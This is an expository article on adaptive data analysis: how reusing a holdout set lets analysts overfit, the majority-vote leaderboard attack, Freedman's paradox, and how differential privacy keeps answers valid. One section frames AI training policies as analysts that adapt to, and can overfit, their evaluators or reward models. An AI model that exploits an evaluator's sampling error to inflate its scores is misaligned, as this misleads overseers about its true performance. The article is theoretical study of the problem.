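# Adaptive data analysis and the reusable holdout as a theory of AI systems that adapt to their evaluators

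## What a holdout set guarantees, and how repeated questions are modelled

Adaptive data analysis is a field on the border of statistics and theoretical computer science that studies how reliable conclusions are when people choose later questions about a data set based on earlier answers from it. Classical statistical theory mostly assumes that the analyst settles on the questions before looking at the data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) formulated the problem in general terms in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, credit that work and a 2014 paper by Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman with starting the formal study of the problem.

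In machine learning, the problem arises with the holdout set. Suppose a team has trained a classifier, a program that assigns each photograph one label from a fixed list. The team has set aside 10,000 labelled photographs that it did not use in training. The classifier labels 8,700 of them correctly, and the team would like to conclude that the classifier gets about 87% of photographs right.

The theory models "photographs in general" as a population, which is a fixed, unknown probability distribution over examples. Here, each example is a photograph with its correct label. A sample is a set of n examples drawn independently from the population, and a holdout set is a sample that developers keep out of training and use to estimate performance. The classifier's population accuracy, which nobody can observe, is the probability that it correctly labels a new example drawn from the population.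 The 87% is its sample accuracy, and the gap between the two accuracies is the sampling error.

A statistical query is a request for the population average of a function that gives every example a value between 0 and 1. A classifier's accuracy and error rate are both averages of this kind. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) write the error rate using a function that is 1 on examples the classifier gets wrong and 0 on those it gets right; for accuracy, the two values are swapped. Dwork and colleagues point out that statistical queries cover means and correlations as well as the error of any predictive model, and that an analyst can carry out most standard analyses through them without touching the data directly.

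### From one classifier to a thousand

How far can the sample accuracy stray from the population accuracy? If the 10,000 photographs had no influence on the classifier, scoring it resembles tossing a biased coin 10,000 times, the comparison that Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, uses in his textbook. Each photograph is a separate toss, and the chance of a correct label is the population accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance of a misleading run of tosses:

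P(|sample accuracy − population accuracy| ≥ α) ≤ 2·exp(−2nα²)

The probability is over the draw of the holdout set. With n = 10,000, the right-hand side equals 5% when α is about 0.0136, so with 95% confidence the classifier's population accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of 87%.

The proof is short, and the problems discussed later begin in it. Let Xᵢ be the score on photograph i (1 if correct, 0 if not) and μ the population accuracy. For any positive λ, the average of the Xᵢ exceeds μ by at least α exactly when exp(λ·Σ(Xᵢ − μ)) is at least exp(λnα). By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most the expected value of exp(λ·Σ(Xᵢ − μ)) divided by exp(λnα). The exponential is a product with one factor per photograph, and because the scores are independent, its expected value equals the product of the n separate expected values. Each of these is at most exp(λ²/8), since Xᵢ lies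 between 0 and 1 and has mean μ. The bound is therefore exp(nλ²/8 − λnα), which is smallest at λ = 4α, where it equals exp(−2nα²). The same argument gives the same bound for an average at least α below μ, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

Now let the team have 1,000 classifiers, all of them fixed before anyone opens the holdout set, and let it want every one of the 1,000 estimates to be good at once. The tool for this is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities. For k classifiers the chance of any error of α or more is then at most 2k·exp(−2nα²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability β and solving for α gives

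α = √( ln(2k/β) / (2n) )

For k = 1,000, n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 40,000, or about 10.6, and α is 0.023. With 95% confidence, all 1,000 estimates are therefore within about 2.3 percentage points of the truth. Going from one classifier to a thousand widens the margin by less than a point, and a million classifiers would widen it only to 3.0 points. Bassily and colleagues note that the logarithm of k in this formula corresponds to the Bonferroni correction, the classical adjustment for testing many hypotheses on one data set.

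The margin grows this slowly with the number of classifiers because of the exponential in Hoeffding's inequality. Chebyshev's inequality, an older tool that uses only the variance, gives a tolerable margin of 2.2 points for a single classifier in the example. With the same union bound over 1,000 classifiers, it gives a margin of 71 points, which is useless.

Hoeffding's inequality is itself conservative, since it holds for every possible accuracy, including the worst case of 50%, where scores vary most. Mania and colleagues calculated the binomial probabilities numerically for ImageNet, a widely used image-classification benchmark with 50,000 validation images, assuming that every model had an accuracy of 75.6%. They found that the estimates for 257,397 models fixed in advance could all be within one percentage point of the true accuracy with 95% probability. The formula above gives this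 guarantee for only about 550 models. A holdout set of ordinary size can therefore accurately evaluate a very large number of models if they are chosen independently of its data.

### Where the argument needs independence

The union bound does not require independence. It holds however the events overlap, so the 1,000 classifiers may be near copies of one another. Independence matters one step earlier, when the team applies Hoeffding's inequality to each classifier. That step assumes that the scores on different photographs are independent and that each score has the population accuracy as its mean. Both assumptions hold if the classifier is independent of the holdout set, but both may fail if someone used those photographs to shape the classifier.

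The one-nearest-neighbour rule, which Seldin discusses, is an extreme case. It gives a new item the label of the most similar item in its memory. If that memory holds the 10,000 holdout photographs and the rule is scored on those same photographs, each one's nearest neighbour is itself. Every score is then 1 (barring identical photographs with different labels), whatever the population accuracy. The scores therefore do not have μ as their mean, and taking more photographs would not help.

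The requirement is only that the list of candidates be independent of the sample. The team may look at all 1,000 scores and pick the winner, and the 2.3-point guarantee still covers it, because the guarantee holds for all 1,000 classifiers at once. The winner's score will tend to overstate its accuracy. If every classifier had a true accuracy of 87% and their errors on the sample were unrelated, the best of the thousand would typically score about 88.1%, a bias of 1.1 points, which is within the margin.

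The guarantee lapses when the scores begin to influence what goes on the list. Seldin gives a familiar example. A researcher tunes a nearest-neighbour classifier on validation data and measures it once on a test set. Unhappy with the result, the researcher trains a neural network instead and keeps it because its test error is lower. The researcher has now used the test set to choose between the two methods, so its estimate of the network's error is no longer unbiased. The harm is slight with only two methods, but if the researcher then adjusts the network in response to its test score, the classifier itself depends on the test data. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes teams in machine learning competitions routinely doing this over many submissions.

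Mania and colleagues extend the union bound to this case by counting every classifier that the researcher might have tried. Accuracy on n photographs can take n + 1 values, so with 10,000 photographs, a researcher who follows a fixed rule has 10,001 possible second classifiers, one for each possible first score. The thousandth classifier is one of as many as 10,001 to the power of 999. With that many possible classifiers, the margin in the formula grows to about 68 percentage points. Such a weak bound does not prove that errors of that size occur, but an analyst who combines earlier scores cleverly can produce large errors.

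Using fresh data for each question, as textbooks advise, would restore independence, but it requires many more labelled examples. If the team splits its 10,000 photographs into 1,000 separate holdout sets, each has only ten photographs, too few to judge a classifier reliably. Giving each of 1,000 questions a new set of the original size would require ten million labelled photographs.

### The game between analyst and mechanism

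To study reuse in general, the theory replaces the team and its photographs with a game for two players. The mechanism is the procedure that holds the sample and decides what to answer. The analyst is whoever chooses the queries. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, a survey of the field, sets out the rules in roughly this form:

1. The mechanism receives a sample of n independent draws from the population. It does not know the population, and the analyst does not see the sample.
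2. The analyst poses a statistical query.
3. The mechanism answers with a number.
4. The analyst studies the answer and poses the next query, and so on until there have been k queries.

The transcript is the record of all queries and answers so far. A query is adaptive if the analyst chose it based on earlier answers from the same sample. This choice may depend on the transcript in any way.

The mechanism succeeds if all k answers are within α of the population values. Even one bad answer in a thousand counts as failure, because that is the result an analyst is likely to publish. In Smith's definition, a mechanism is accurate for k queries if it succeeds with probability at least 1 − β against every analyst and on every population. The value of β is a convention; *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) sets it at one in ten.

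The target is the population value. *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (2022) defines two kinds of accuracy, one measured against the sample and the other against the population. A mechanism that reports the exact sample average, as an ordinary leaderboard does, is perfectly accurate by the first measure. It can still lose the game if the analyst arrives at a query whose sample average is far from the population value. The rules also allow the mechanism to round its answers or add random noise to them, and much of the theory concerns what it gains by doing so.

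An analyst who fixes 1,000 classifiers in advance plays the game while ignoring the answers. Answering with exact averages works well against such an analyst, with an error that grows only as √(log k / n). *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) sorts the cases between this and full adaptivity by the number of rounds, where a round is a batch of queries that do not depend on one another's answers. Scoring 999 classifiers and then building one more from the results takes two rounds. Adjusting a single classifier after every score takes as many rounds as there are queries.

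The mechanism must succeed against every analyst, including one trying to make it fail. *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* explains that a mechanism that withstands a hostile analyst also withstands all the others, so nobody has to describe how real analysts think. The requirement even covers an analyst who already knows the population, because the definition fixes the population first and then ranges over all analysts. The only restriction, which Smith stresses, is that the analyst's choices may depend on the mechanism's outputs but not directly on the data. Few researchers are trying to mislead themselves, so a guarantee against the worst analyst may be far too cautious for a typical one.

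The analyst does not have to be a single person. Bassily and colleagues observe that adaptivity is close to unavoidable when research groups publish on overlapping data after reading each other's earlier papers. Even if no one does anything improper, the community as a whole is an adaptive analyst, with the published literature as its transcript. An automatic search over training settings is also an analyst if it uses past scores to decide what to try next. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used AI agents built on the language model Claude as analysts. Over many iterations, their agent edits training code, trains a model, requests a score on validation data that it cannot see, and decides what to try next.

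In that experiment, the AI system is separate from the models it submits for scoring. In much of present-day AI training, the system being adjusted is itself scored. A policy is an AI system seen as a rule that maps inputs to a probability distribution over outputs or actions. An evaluator is whatever assigns the score, which may be a test set with a metric, a person, or another model acting as judge. A reward model is an evaluator trained on human preferences to predict how good an output is. During training, the evaluator scores the policy's outputs, an optimisation procedure changes the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and the cycle repeats, often many thousands of times.

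An AI policy that adapts to its evaluator closely resembles the analyst in this game. Each version of the policy depends on the scores that earlier versions received, just as each of the analyst's queries depends on earlier answers. The policy doesn't need to intend to score well to count as an analyst, because the theory assumes nothing about an analyst's motives or methods. But the theory's guarantees and limits carry over only if the policy and its evaluator follow the rules of the game. Among other things, the population must stay fixed, and the policy must have no access to the sample except through the answers.

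## How answers from a holdout set let an analyst overfit to it

An analyst who sees only the scores from a holdout set can still build a classifier that scores well above its true accuracy on that set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to do this, known as the boosting attack or majority-vote attack.

The attack is easiest to follow when there is nothing to learn. Suppose every photograph carries one of two labels, and a fair coin decided each label regardless of what the photograph shows. Every classifier then has a population accuracy of exactly 50%, and any score above that is sampling error. The holdout set again has n = 10,000 photographs, and the mechanism reports exact scores. The analyst proceeds as follows:

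1. Create k classifiers that label every photograph at random, and submit them all.
2. Read the k scores. About half will be slightly above 50% and half slightly below.
3. Flip each classifier that scored below 50%, so that it gives the opposite label on every photograph. A classifier that scored 49.6% now scores 50.4%.
4. Submit one more classifier, which gives each photograph the label that most of the k classifiers now choose.

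Blum and Hardt's version discards the low scorers in step 3. Flipping them is slightly stronger because it uses all k scores.

### What the majority vote scores

Take a single random classifier. The number of holdout photographs it labels correctly has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, which here are 5,000 and 50. A normally distributed quantity lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean, so the classifier typically lands about 40 photographs above or below 5,000. After step 3 it is always above. Its average accuracy on the holdout set is then

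1/2 + 1/√(2πn)

or 50.4%. No photograph is special, so this is also the probability that the flipped classifier is right about any particular holdout photograph.

Now fix one photograph and count the votes on it. The analyst generated the k classifiers separately, so their votes are independent. The number of correct votes has mean k/2 + k/√(2πn) and standard deviation very close to √k/2. The majority is right when the count exceeds k/2, and the mean lies above that threshold by √(2k/(πn)) standard deviations. By the normal approximation, the expected holdout accuracy of the vote is

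Φ( √(2k/(πn)) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With k = 1,000, the average photograph receives 504 correct votes out of 1,000, give or take 16. That is a lead of a quarter of a standard deviation, and Φ(0.25) is about 60%. Discarding the low scorers leaves only about 500 voters and gives 57%.

On a new photograph the votes are unrelated to the label, so the majority vote's population accuracy is still 50%, ten points below its accuracy on the holdout set.

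When k is much smaller than n, the overstatement is close to √(k/n)/π. Blum and Hardt prove that their version produces a bias of at least order √(k/n) with probability 2/3, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states the same result. For 10,000 photographs, the table compares the overstatement with the 95% margin that the union bound gives for k classifiers fixed in advance.

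| Classifiers scored (k) | Overstatement from the attack | Margin if all were fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 points | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 10.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 10,000 | 28.8 points | 2.5 points |

The attack exceeds the margin after fewer than 40 queries.

### Why one adaptive step is enough

The analyst adapts only once. The 1,000 random classifiers do not depend on any score, so the guarantee for fixed classifiers covers them. With 95% confidence, all their scores are within 2.3 points of the truth, and most are within half a point. The analyst then uses these accurate scores to construct a query that the mechanism answers very inaccurately.

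The analyst can do this using only the sampling error in earlier answers. A deviation of 0.4 points from 50% is worthless as information about the population, but it shows whether a random classifier or its opposite agrees with more of the 10,000 holdout labels. Each answer reveals very little about the labels, but when the classifiers are combined in the vote, this information adds up in proportion to k, while the random disagreement among them grows only as √k.

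Keeping the test examples secret does not prevent this, because the attack never looks at them. Blum and Hardt had in mind competitions like those on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning contests, where participants can see the test examples but not the labels and submit guesses for the labels. In a simulation with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score, the analyst did not need to know which 4,000 they were. The final submission got a strongly inflated score on the public leaderboard but did about as well as random guessing on the other 8,000 labels.

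An organiser could also hide the photographs and accept only programs, which the organiser would run. The analyst would then submit programs that each use a different formula to compute an arbitrary but repeatable label from a photograph's pixels, and finally submit one that runs them all and takes the vote. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* states the attack in this more general form, using random predictors instead of lists of labels.

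Light rounding does not help either. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt's result holds for rounding as coarse as 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 photographs. A mechanism has to withhold more information than such rounding does, and *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) gives a variant of the attack for a leaderboard designed to resist the original.

### Freedman's paradox

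Analysts seldom submit random classifiers, but a routine statistical procedure has much the same structure. The statistician David Freedman demonstrated this in 1983, three decades before the formal theory. He generated a table of random numbers with 100 rows and 51 columns, and treated one column as the response and the other 50 as possible predictors. The columns were independent, so none of the predictors was related to the response. He fitted a linear regression with all 50 variables, kept those that looked significant, and fitted a second regression to the same 100 rows using only those variables.

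Freedman ran his simulation ten times. Alexej (2017) repeated it 1,000 times in *Freedman's paradox*, keeping for the second regression only the variables that passed a test at the 25% level in the first. The overall p-value, the probability of a fit at least this strong if no relationship exists, averaged 0.50 in the first regression, as it should for pure noise, and 0.011 in the second, below the usual 5% threshold. The F statistic, which compares the explained variation with what noise would produce and should be near 1 here, rose from 1.05 to 3.28.

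About a quarter of the 50 variables, 12 or 13, pass a test at the 25% level by luck. The selected variables accounted for 31% of the variation in the response. A dozen noise variables picked in advance would have accounted for about 12%, since each variable fitted to 100 rows accounts for about 1% by chance. Like the majority vote, the second regression combines the variables that happened to line up with the response in these 100 rows, and the analyst then measures the combination on the same rows. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) therefore treats the paradox as a case of adaptive analysis, though statisticians do not usually describe it that way.

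Selection also makes confidence intervals unreliable. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, ran a smaller version of this simulation with 40 rows and 20 unrelated variables. They used stepwise selection, an automatic procedure that adds and removes variables according to their p-values. With the software's default threshold of 0.15, the nominal 95% intervals for the selected variables contained the true value, zero, only about 42% of the time. With a threshold of 0.05, they never contained it, because a variable passes a 5% test only when its 95% interval excludes zero. Averaging over all the possible regressions instead of choosing one brought coverage back to about 95%.

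### Adaptivity without intent

The majority-vote attack is deliberate, and Freedman's procedure involves looking at 50 results. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that a researcher can overfit even when acting in good faith and performing only one test.

Gelman and Loken write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices in the analysis, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare. If the researcher fixes φ beforehand, the p-value is valid. In fishing, the researcher computes the test for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken are concerned with a case between these, T(y; φ(y)), in which the researcher computes only one test but would have chosen a different one if the data had come out differently.

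Their example is a study of how Democrats' and Republicans' scores on a mathematics test depend on whether its questions concern health care or the military. The researcher expects context to matter. An effect found only among men would fit this theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect found only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. The researcher must also decide how to treat independents and where to divide a seven-point scale of party identification. A researcher who sees a pattern among the men and tests it has run only one test and hasn't searched through several for a significant result. Yet many other patterns would have led to an equally reasonable test and an equally publishable result.

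The psychologist Daryl Bem faced a criticism of this kind after he reported that students could foresee the position of erotic pictures on a screen, but not of other pictures. He and two colleagues replied that earlier research had suggested the hypothesis and that nobody had explored the data. Gelman and Loken accept this account of his motives but answer that the theory could also have explained other results. For example, if the students had done significantly worse than chance on the erotic pictures, one could have said that arousal interfered with the ability.

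The argument depends on what researchers would have done with data they never saw, which nobody can observe. Gelman and Loken's evidence is indirect. The researchers they discuss defended themselves by saying they had run only one analysis, but none claimed to have settled every detail in advance. Gelman and Loken also concede that the problem would be minor in studies with large effects, large samples and precise measurements.

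### Counting the queries that could have been asked

A Bonferroni correction would not help Gelman and Loken's researcher, because it multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, and this researcher runs only one.

The correction also fails against the majority-vote attack, where the number of queries is large and known exactly. For a classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of scoring at least 60% on 10,000 coin-flip labels at no more than exp(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷. Multiplying by the analyst's 1,001 queries gives about 10⁻⁸⁴, so an analyst who applies the correction would still conclude with overwhelming confidence that a worthless classifier beats chance.

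The correction is valid for a list of 1,001 classifiers drawn up before anyone opens the holdout set. The first 1,000 were on such a list, but the majority vote was not. After each score the analyst either kept a classifier or flipped it, so the scores selected one vote from as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ones, a number with 302 digits. Those possible votes do form a list fixed in advance, because the random classifiers determine all of them before any scoring. A union bound over that list is therefore legitimate. It replaces ln k in the margin with k·ln 2:

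α = √( (k·ln 2 + ln(2/β)) / (2n) )

For k = 1,000 and β = 0.05, this is 18.7 points. The attack achieves ten points, more than half the bound, and both grow as √(k/n), so the wider margin is mostly justified.

Blum and Hardt arrange all the queries an analyst might ask in a tree, with the first query at the root and a branch for each possible answer. An analysis follows only one path of k queries, but the path depends on the data, so a guarantee has to hold at every node. The tree contains only k different queries if the analyst ignores the answers, because every node at a given depth then holds the same query, but the number can grow exponentially with k if the analyst adapts. The margin depends on the logarithm of this number, so it grows with √k for an adaptive analyst and only with √(log k) for one who plans every query beforehand.

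Dwork and colleagues express the same count in bits, using the description length of the earlier answers, which is the number of bits needed to write them all down. If that length is b, there are at most 2ᵇ versions of the next analysis, so its chance of failure is at most 2ᵇ times what it would be on fresh data.

The tree also explains Gelman's (2016) objection, in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, to a statement by the American Statistical Association. The association had said that readers of a p-value need to know how many analyses the researchers conducted, and which ones. Gelman agreed but thought this was not enough, because a valid p-value also depends on the analyses they would have conducted on different data. Even a complete log of a project records only one path through the tree, not the branches the researchers would have taken if the data had been different.

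The number of branches depends on how much of each answer the analyst can use. If the analyst uses exact scores, the margin is the 68 points calculated earlier. The majority vote uses only whether each score was above or below one half, which reduces the margin to 18.7 points.

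## Why differential privacy keeps the answers valid

A mechanism can resist the majority-vote attack by adding random noise to its answers, and differential privacy gives a way to work out how much noise it needs. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a data set, but it is useful here even when the data are not confidential. If no single photograph has much influence on the answers, the analyst's later classifiers cannot depend much on any single photograph either, which is enough to keep sample averages close to population averages.

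### Two samples that differ in one photograph

Let S and S′ be two possible holdout sets that are identical except for one photograph. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

P(M(S) ∈ E) ≤ exp(ε)·P(M(S′) ∈ E) + δ

With ε = 0.1, replacing one photograph can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%, plus δ. The δ term allows for rare outputs that exceed the 10.5% limit. It should be far smaller than 1/n, because a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen holdout photograph satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

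A mechanism that reports exact averages is not differentially private. Suppose a classifier labels 8,700 of the 10,000 photographs in S correctly and 8,701 of those in S′. The mechanism then answers 87.00% with probability 1 on S and probability 0 on S′, so no value of ε satisfies the definition.

The Laplace mechanism adds noise z with density exp(−|z|/b)/(2b), where b sets the typical size of the noise. Replacing one photograph moves the sample average by at most 1/n. Moving the centre of this density by 1/n changes its height at any point by a factor of at most exp(1/(nb)), so setting b = 1/(nε) gives (ε, 0)-differential privacy. For 10,000 photographs and ε = 0.1, b is a tenth of a percentage point. The chance of an answer above 87.1% is then 18.4% for S and 20.3% for S′, and their ratio is exactly exp(0.1).

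The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The ratio of two shifted normal densities grows without limit far from the centre, so the mechanism needs a positive δ to cover extreme outcomes. But very large noise values are rarer than under the Laplace distribution, which helps when thousands of answers must all be accurate.

### Composition and post-processing

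Privacy weakens as the analyst receives more answers, but adaptive composition limits how much. The probability of a transcript of k answers is the product of each answer's probability given everything before it. If each answer is (ε, 0)-private, switching from S to S′ changes each of these probabilities by a factor of at most exp(ε), and the probability of the whole transcript by a factor of at most exp(kε). The bound for each answer holds for any query, so it doesn't matter how the analyst chose it.

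The total kε is pessimistic, because some answers make S look more likely and others S′. The logarithms of the factors partly cancel, as in a random walk, and their sum is typically of order ε√k. More precisely, if each answer is (ε, δ)-private with ε at most 1, then for any δ′ > 0 the transcript is private with parameters

ε√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + 2kε² and kδ + δ′

For 1,000 answers with ε = 0.001 each, simple addition gives a total ε of 1. The sharper bound gives about 0.17 when δ′ is one in a million.

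The other property, post-processing, is that anything computed from a private output without further access to the sample is private with the same parameters. This is because any event about the computed result is also an event about the output. An analyst's next query is such a computation, so Dwork and colleagues treat the mechanism and the analyst together as a single private algorithm that takes in a sample and outputs a query, whatever the analyst's strategy.

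Older notions of stability lack both properties. They typically measure how far an output moves when one data point changes. An exact average is very stable by that measure, since it moves by at most 1/n. But if an analyst flips every classifier that scores below 50%, changing one photograph can move a score across that threshold and reverse the classifier. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* mentions an extreme case in which the digits of a single exact answer, given with unlimited precision, can encode the entire data set. Smith explains that the remedy is to require the output's probability distribution to be stable, since later computation cannot undo that kind of stability.

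### Swapping one photograph for a fresh one

A short argument links privacy to accuracy, and Bassily and colleagues trace it to Frank McSherry in 2008 or earlier. Suppose a private procedure uses the sample S to choose a query q. Let q(S) be the query's average over the sample, q(P) its average over the population, and x′ a fresh photograph from the population.

1. The expected value of q(S) is the average, over the n photographs, of the expected value of q(xᵢ), the score that the chosen query gives to photograph i.
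2. Replace photograph i with x′, run the procedure on the altered sample, and call the resulting query q′. The two samples differ in one photograph. By privacy, for every threshold z, the probability that q(xᵢ) exceeds z is at most exp(ε) times the probability that q′(xᵢ) does, plus δ. Averaging over all z from 0 to 1 turns these probabilities into expected values, so E[q(xᵢ)] ≤ exp(ε)·E[q′(xᵢ)] + δ.
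3. Photograph i had no part in the choice of q′, so for q′ it is a fresh draw from the population. The altered sample also has the same distribution as the original one. Hence E[q′(xᵢ)] = E[q(P)].

Together, these steps give E[q(S)] ≤ exp(ε)·E[q(P)] + δ. Since q(P) is at most 1, the expected sample average exceeds the expected population average by at most exp(ε) − 1 + δ, which is roughly ε + δ for small ε. A symmetric argument gives the same bound in the other direction.

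In the coin-flip example, where q(P) is always 50%, the classifiers found by a procedure with ε = 0.1 and negligible δ average at most 55.3% accuracy on the holdout. The majority vote over 1,000 exact scores averaged 60%, which would require an ε of at least 0.18.

### From the average to every answer

A small expected gap does not rule out large errors. A procedure might choose a badly overfitted query only once in twenty runs, or its overestimates and underestimates might cancel. Transfer theorems use privacy to guarantee that, with high probability, all k answers are accurate.

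Suppose a mechanism's answers are all within α of the sample averages, except with probability αβ, and its transcript is (α, αβ)-differentially private. Bassily and colleagues prove that all its answers are then within a constant times α of the population averages, except with probability at most a constant times β.

The proof uses a hypothetical algorithm, called the monitor, that receives the population distribution and the transcripts of about 1/β runs of the game, each with its own independent sample. The monitor returns the query with the largest error in any run, along with the run it came from. If a single run produced a bad query with probability β, then at least one of the 1/β runs would do so with probability of about 63%, and the monitor's choice would have a large expected error. But the monitor only processes private transcripts, so its choice is private too. A version of the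 swapping argument for several samples limits its expected error to exp(ε) − 1 + δ/β, which is small if δ is about αβ. Because the monitor already searches through all the queries, the proof needs no union bound over the k queries.

*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) replaces the monitor with a simpler thought experiment. After the game ends, the sample is discarded and another is drawn from the posterior distribution, which is the distribution of samples given the transcript. Any pair of sample and transcript is as likely after this redrawing as before, so answers that were accurate on the original sample are just as likely to be accurate on the new one. Because the mechanism fixed its answers before the redrawing, they must be close to each query's average over the posterior. The argument so far does not use privacy.

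Privacy enters through Bayes' rule. In the case δ = 0, the transcript can change the probability that a given photograph is in a given place in the sample by a factor of at most exp(ε). The posterior average of any query is then within exp(ε) − 1 of its population average. Adding the two distances gives the theorem: if a mechanism is (ε, δ)-private and within α of the sample averages except with probability β, then for any positive c and d its answers are within

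α + (exp(ε) − 1) + c + 2d

of the population averages, except with probability β/c + δ/d.

The same decomposition shows why exact scores can be wrong about the population. An exact score equals the posterior average, so it is consistent with everything the transcript reveals. After the majority vote scores 60%, its posterior average is also 60%, but its population average is still 50%. Differential privacy prevents this error by keeping the posterior average close to the population average. It does not correct errors that the evaluator makes on the whole population, so adding noise to the scores of a biased reward model leaves the bias in place.

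### How many photographs the guarantee costs

The noise has to be small enough to leave the answers useful and large enough to protect the sample. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ puts each answer about σ away from the sample average. The privacy parameter for one answer is about 1/(nσ), since one photograph moves the average by at most 1/n, and composition raises it to √k/(nσ) for k answers. By the transfer theorem, the total error is about

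σ + √k/(nσ)

The error is smallest when its two terms are equal, at σ = k^(1/4)/√n, and is then also of order k^(1/4)/√n. For an error of α, the mechanism therefore needs n of order √k/α². Dwork and colleagues originally obtained √k/α^2.5. Bassily and colleagues reduced the exponent of α to 2, which is the best possible because even one query fixed in advance needs about 1/α² examples. The √k dependence is also close to the best an efficient mechanism can achieve against every analyst.

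Sample splitting, which gives each query its own piece of the data, needs k/α² examples. Noise thus reduces the cost of each further query, but the hidden constants decide when the saving begins. Jung and colleagues provide a formula with all constants included. Let ρ = k/(2n²σ²). The k answers together are (ε, δ)-private with

ε = ρ + 2√( ρ·ln(√(πρ)/δ) )

and, with probability at least 1 − β, all of them are within

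α = zσ + (exp(ε) − 1) + 6δ/β

of the population values. Here z is the number of standard deviations within which all k noise values stay, except with probability δ. The mechanism's designer is free to choose σ and δ so as to make α as small as possible.

Suppose the team wants 1,000 adaptive answers within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. Minimising the formula numerically shows that about 270,000 photographs are enough, with a best σ of about 0.9 points. Noise accounts for about 5.0 of the ten points, privacy for about 4.5 and the last term for about 0.5. Under sample splitting, Hoeffding's inequality requires 530 photographs per query, or 530,000 in total. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of queries.

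| Queries (k) | All fixed in advance | Fresh piece for each query | Reused sample with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 415 | 41,500 | 79,000 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 530,000 | 270,000 |
| 10,000 | 645 | 6,450,000 | 920,000 |

Splitting needs less data up to about 300 queries, and noise needs less beyond that.

The 1,000-query case also shows how noise weakens the majority vote. With 270,000 photographs, the sampling error of a random classifier's score has a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, while the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.9 points. A noisy score is therefore on the same side of 50% as the exact score only about 53% of the time, and the vote's overstatement falls from 1.9 points with exact scores to about 0.2. However, even 1.9 points is well within the ten-point target, so the guarantee is not needed against this analyst.

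The guarantee is useless for a holdout set of ordinary size. With 10,000 photographs and 1,000 queries, the smallest α from the formula is about 53 percentage points, which is worse than the 50-point maximum error of a mechanism that ignores the data and always answers 50%. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the field has had little impact on practice, largely because its concrete bounds beat sample splitting only on enormous data sets.

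The transfer theorem of Bassily and colleagues was a large improvement. *Sampling Without Compromising Accuracy in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) states it with explicit constants, requiring ε = α/64 and noise below α/8. With those constants, the 1,000-query case would need about 16 million photographs, although later numerical tuning of the older proof reduced this somewhat. *A bounded-noise mechanism for differential privacy* (2020) applies a newer transfer theorem with ε = α/8. It also replaces Gaussian noise with noise that cannot exceed a fixed limit, so the largest of k noise values no longer grows with k.

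### Other limits on what answers reveal

Differential privacy limits the influence of each photograph. Several other guarantees instead limit how much the transcript reveals about the sample as a whole. In their paper on holdout reuse, Dwork and colleagues define max-information as the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing an output can raise the probability of any particular sample:

max over s and y of log₂( P(S = s | Y = y) / P(S = s) )

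where Y is the output. If this is at most m bits, every combination of sample and output is at most 2ᵐ times as likely as it would be if the two were independent. Any bad event is therefore at most 2ᵐ times as likely as it would be on fresh data. For example, a classifier fixed in advance misses its population accuracy by five points on 10,000 photographs with probability of at most 4 × 10⁻²². After a transcript with 50 bits of max-information, the chance for a classifier chosen from it is still below one in a million.

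Bounds on max-information also hold under post-processing and adaptive composition. Max-information covers both differential privacy and guarantees based on the description length of the answers, so an analysis can combine steps of both kinds. Dwork and colleagues connected differential privacy to max-information only for δ = 0, where the connection holds even if the data points are not independent. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) extends the connection to positive δ, but only for independent data points.

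Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, use mutual information, which averages over samples and outputs where max-information takes the worst case. For queries with values between 0 and 1, their bound implies that the expected gap between the sample and population averages of a selected query is at most

√( I/(2n) )

where I is the mutual information, in natural units, between the selection and the sample averages of all the candidates. An analyst who ignores the data has I = 0 and no bias. Picking the best of 1,000 classifiers gives I of at most ln 1,000, and so a bias of at most 1.9 points on 10,000 photographs. The bound also adjusts to the data. If one classifier is far better than the rest, almost any sample would lead to the same choice, so I is close to zero and the winner's score is nearly unbiased. Differential privacy has no counterpart to this,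 since it depends only on the procedure.

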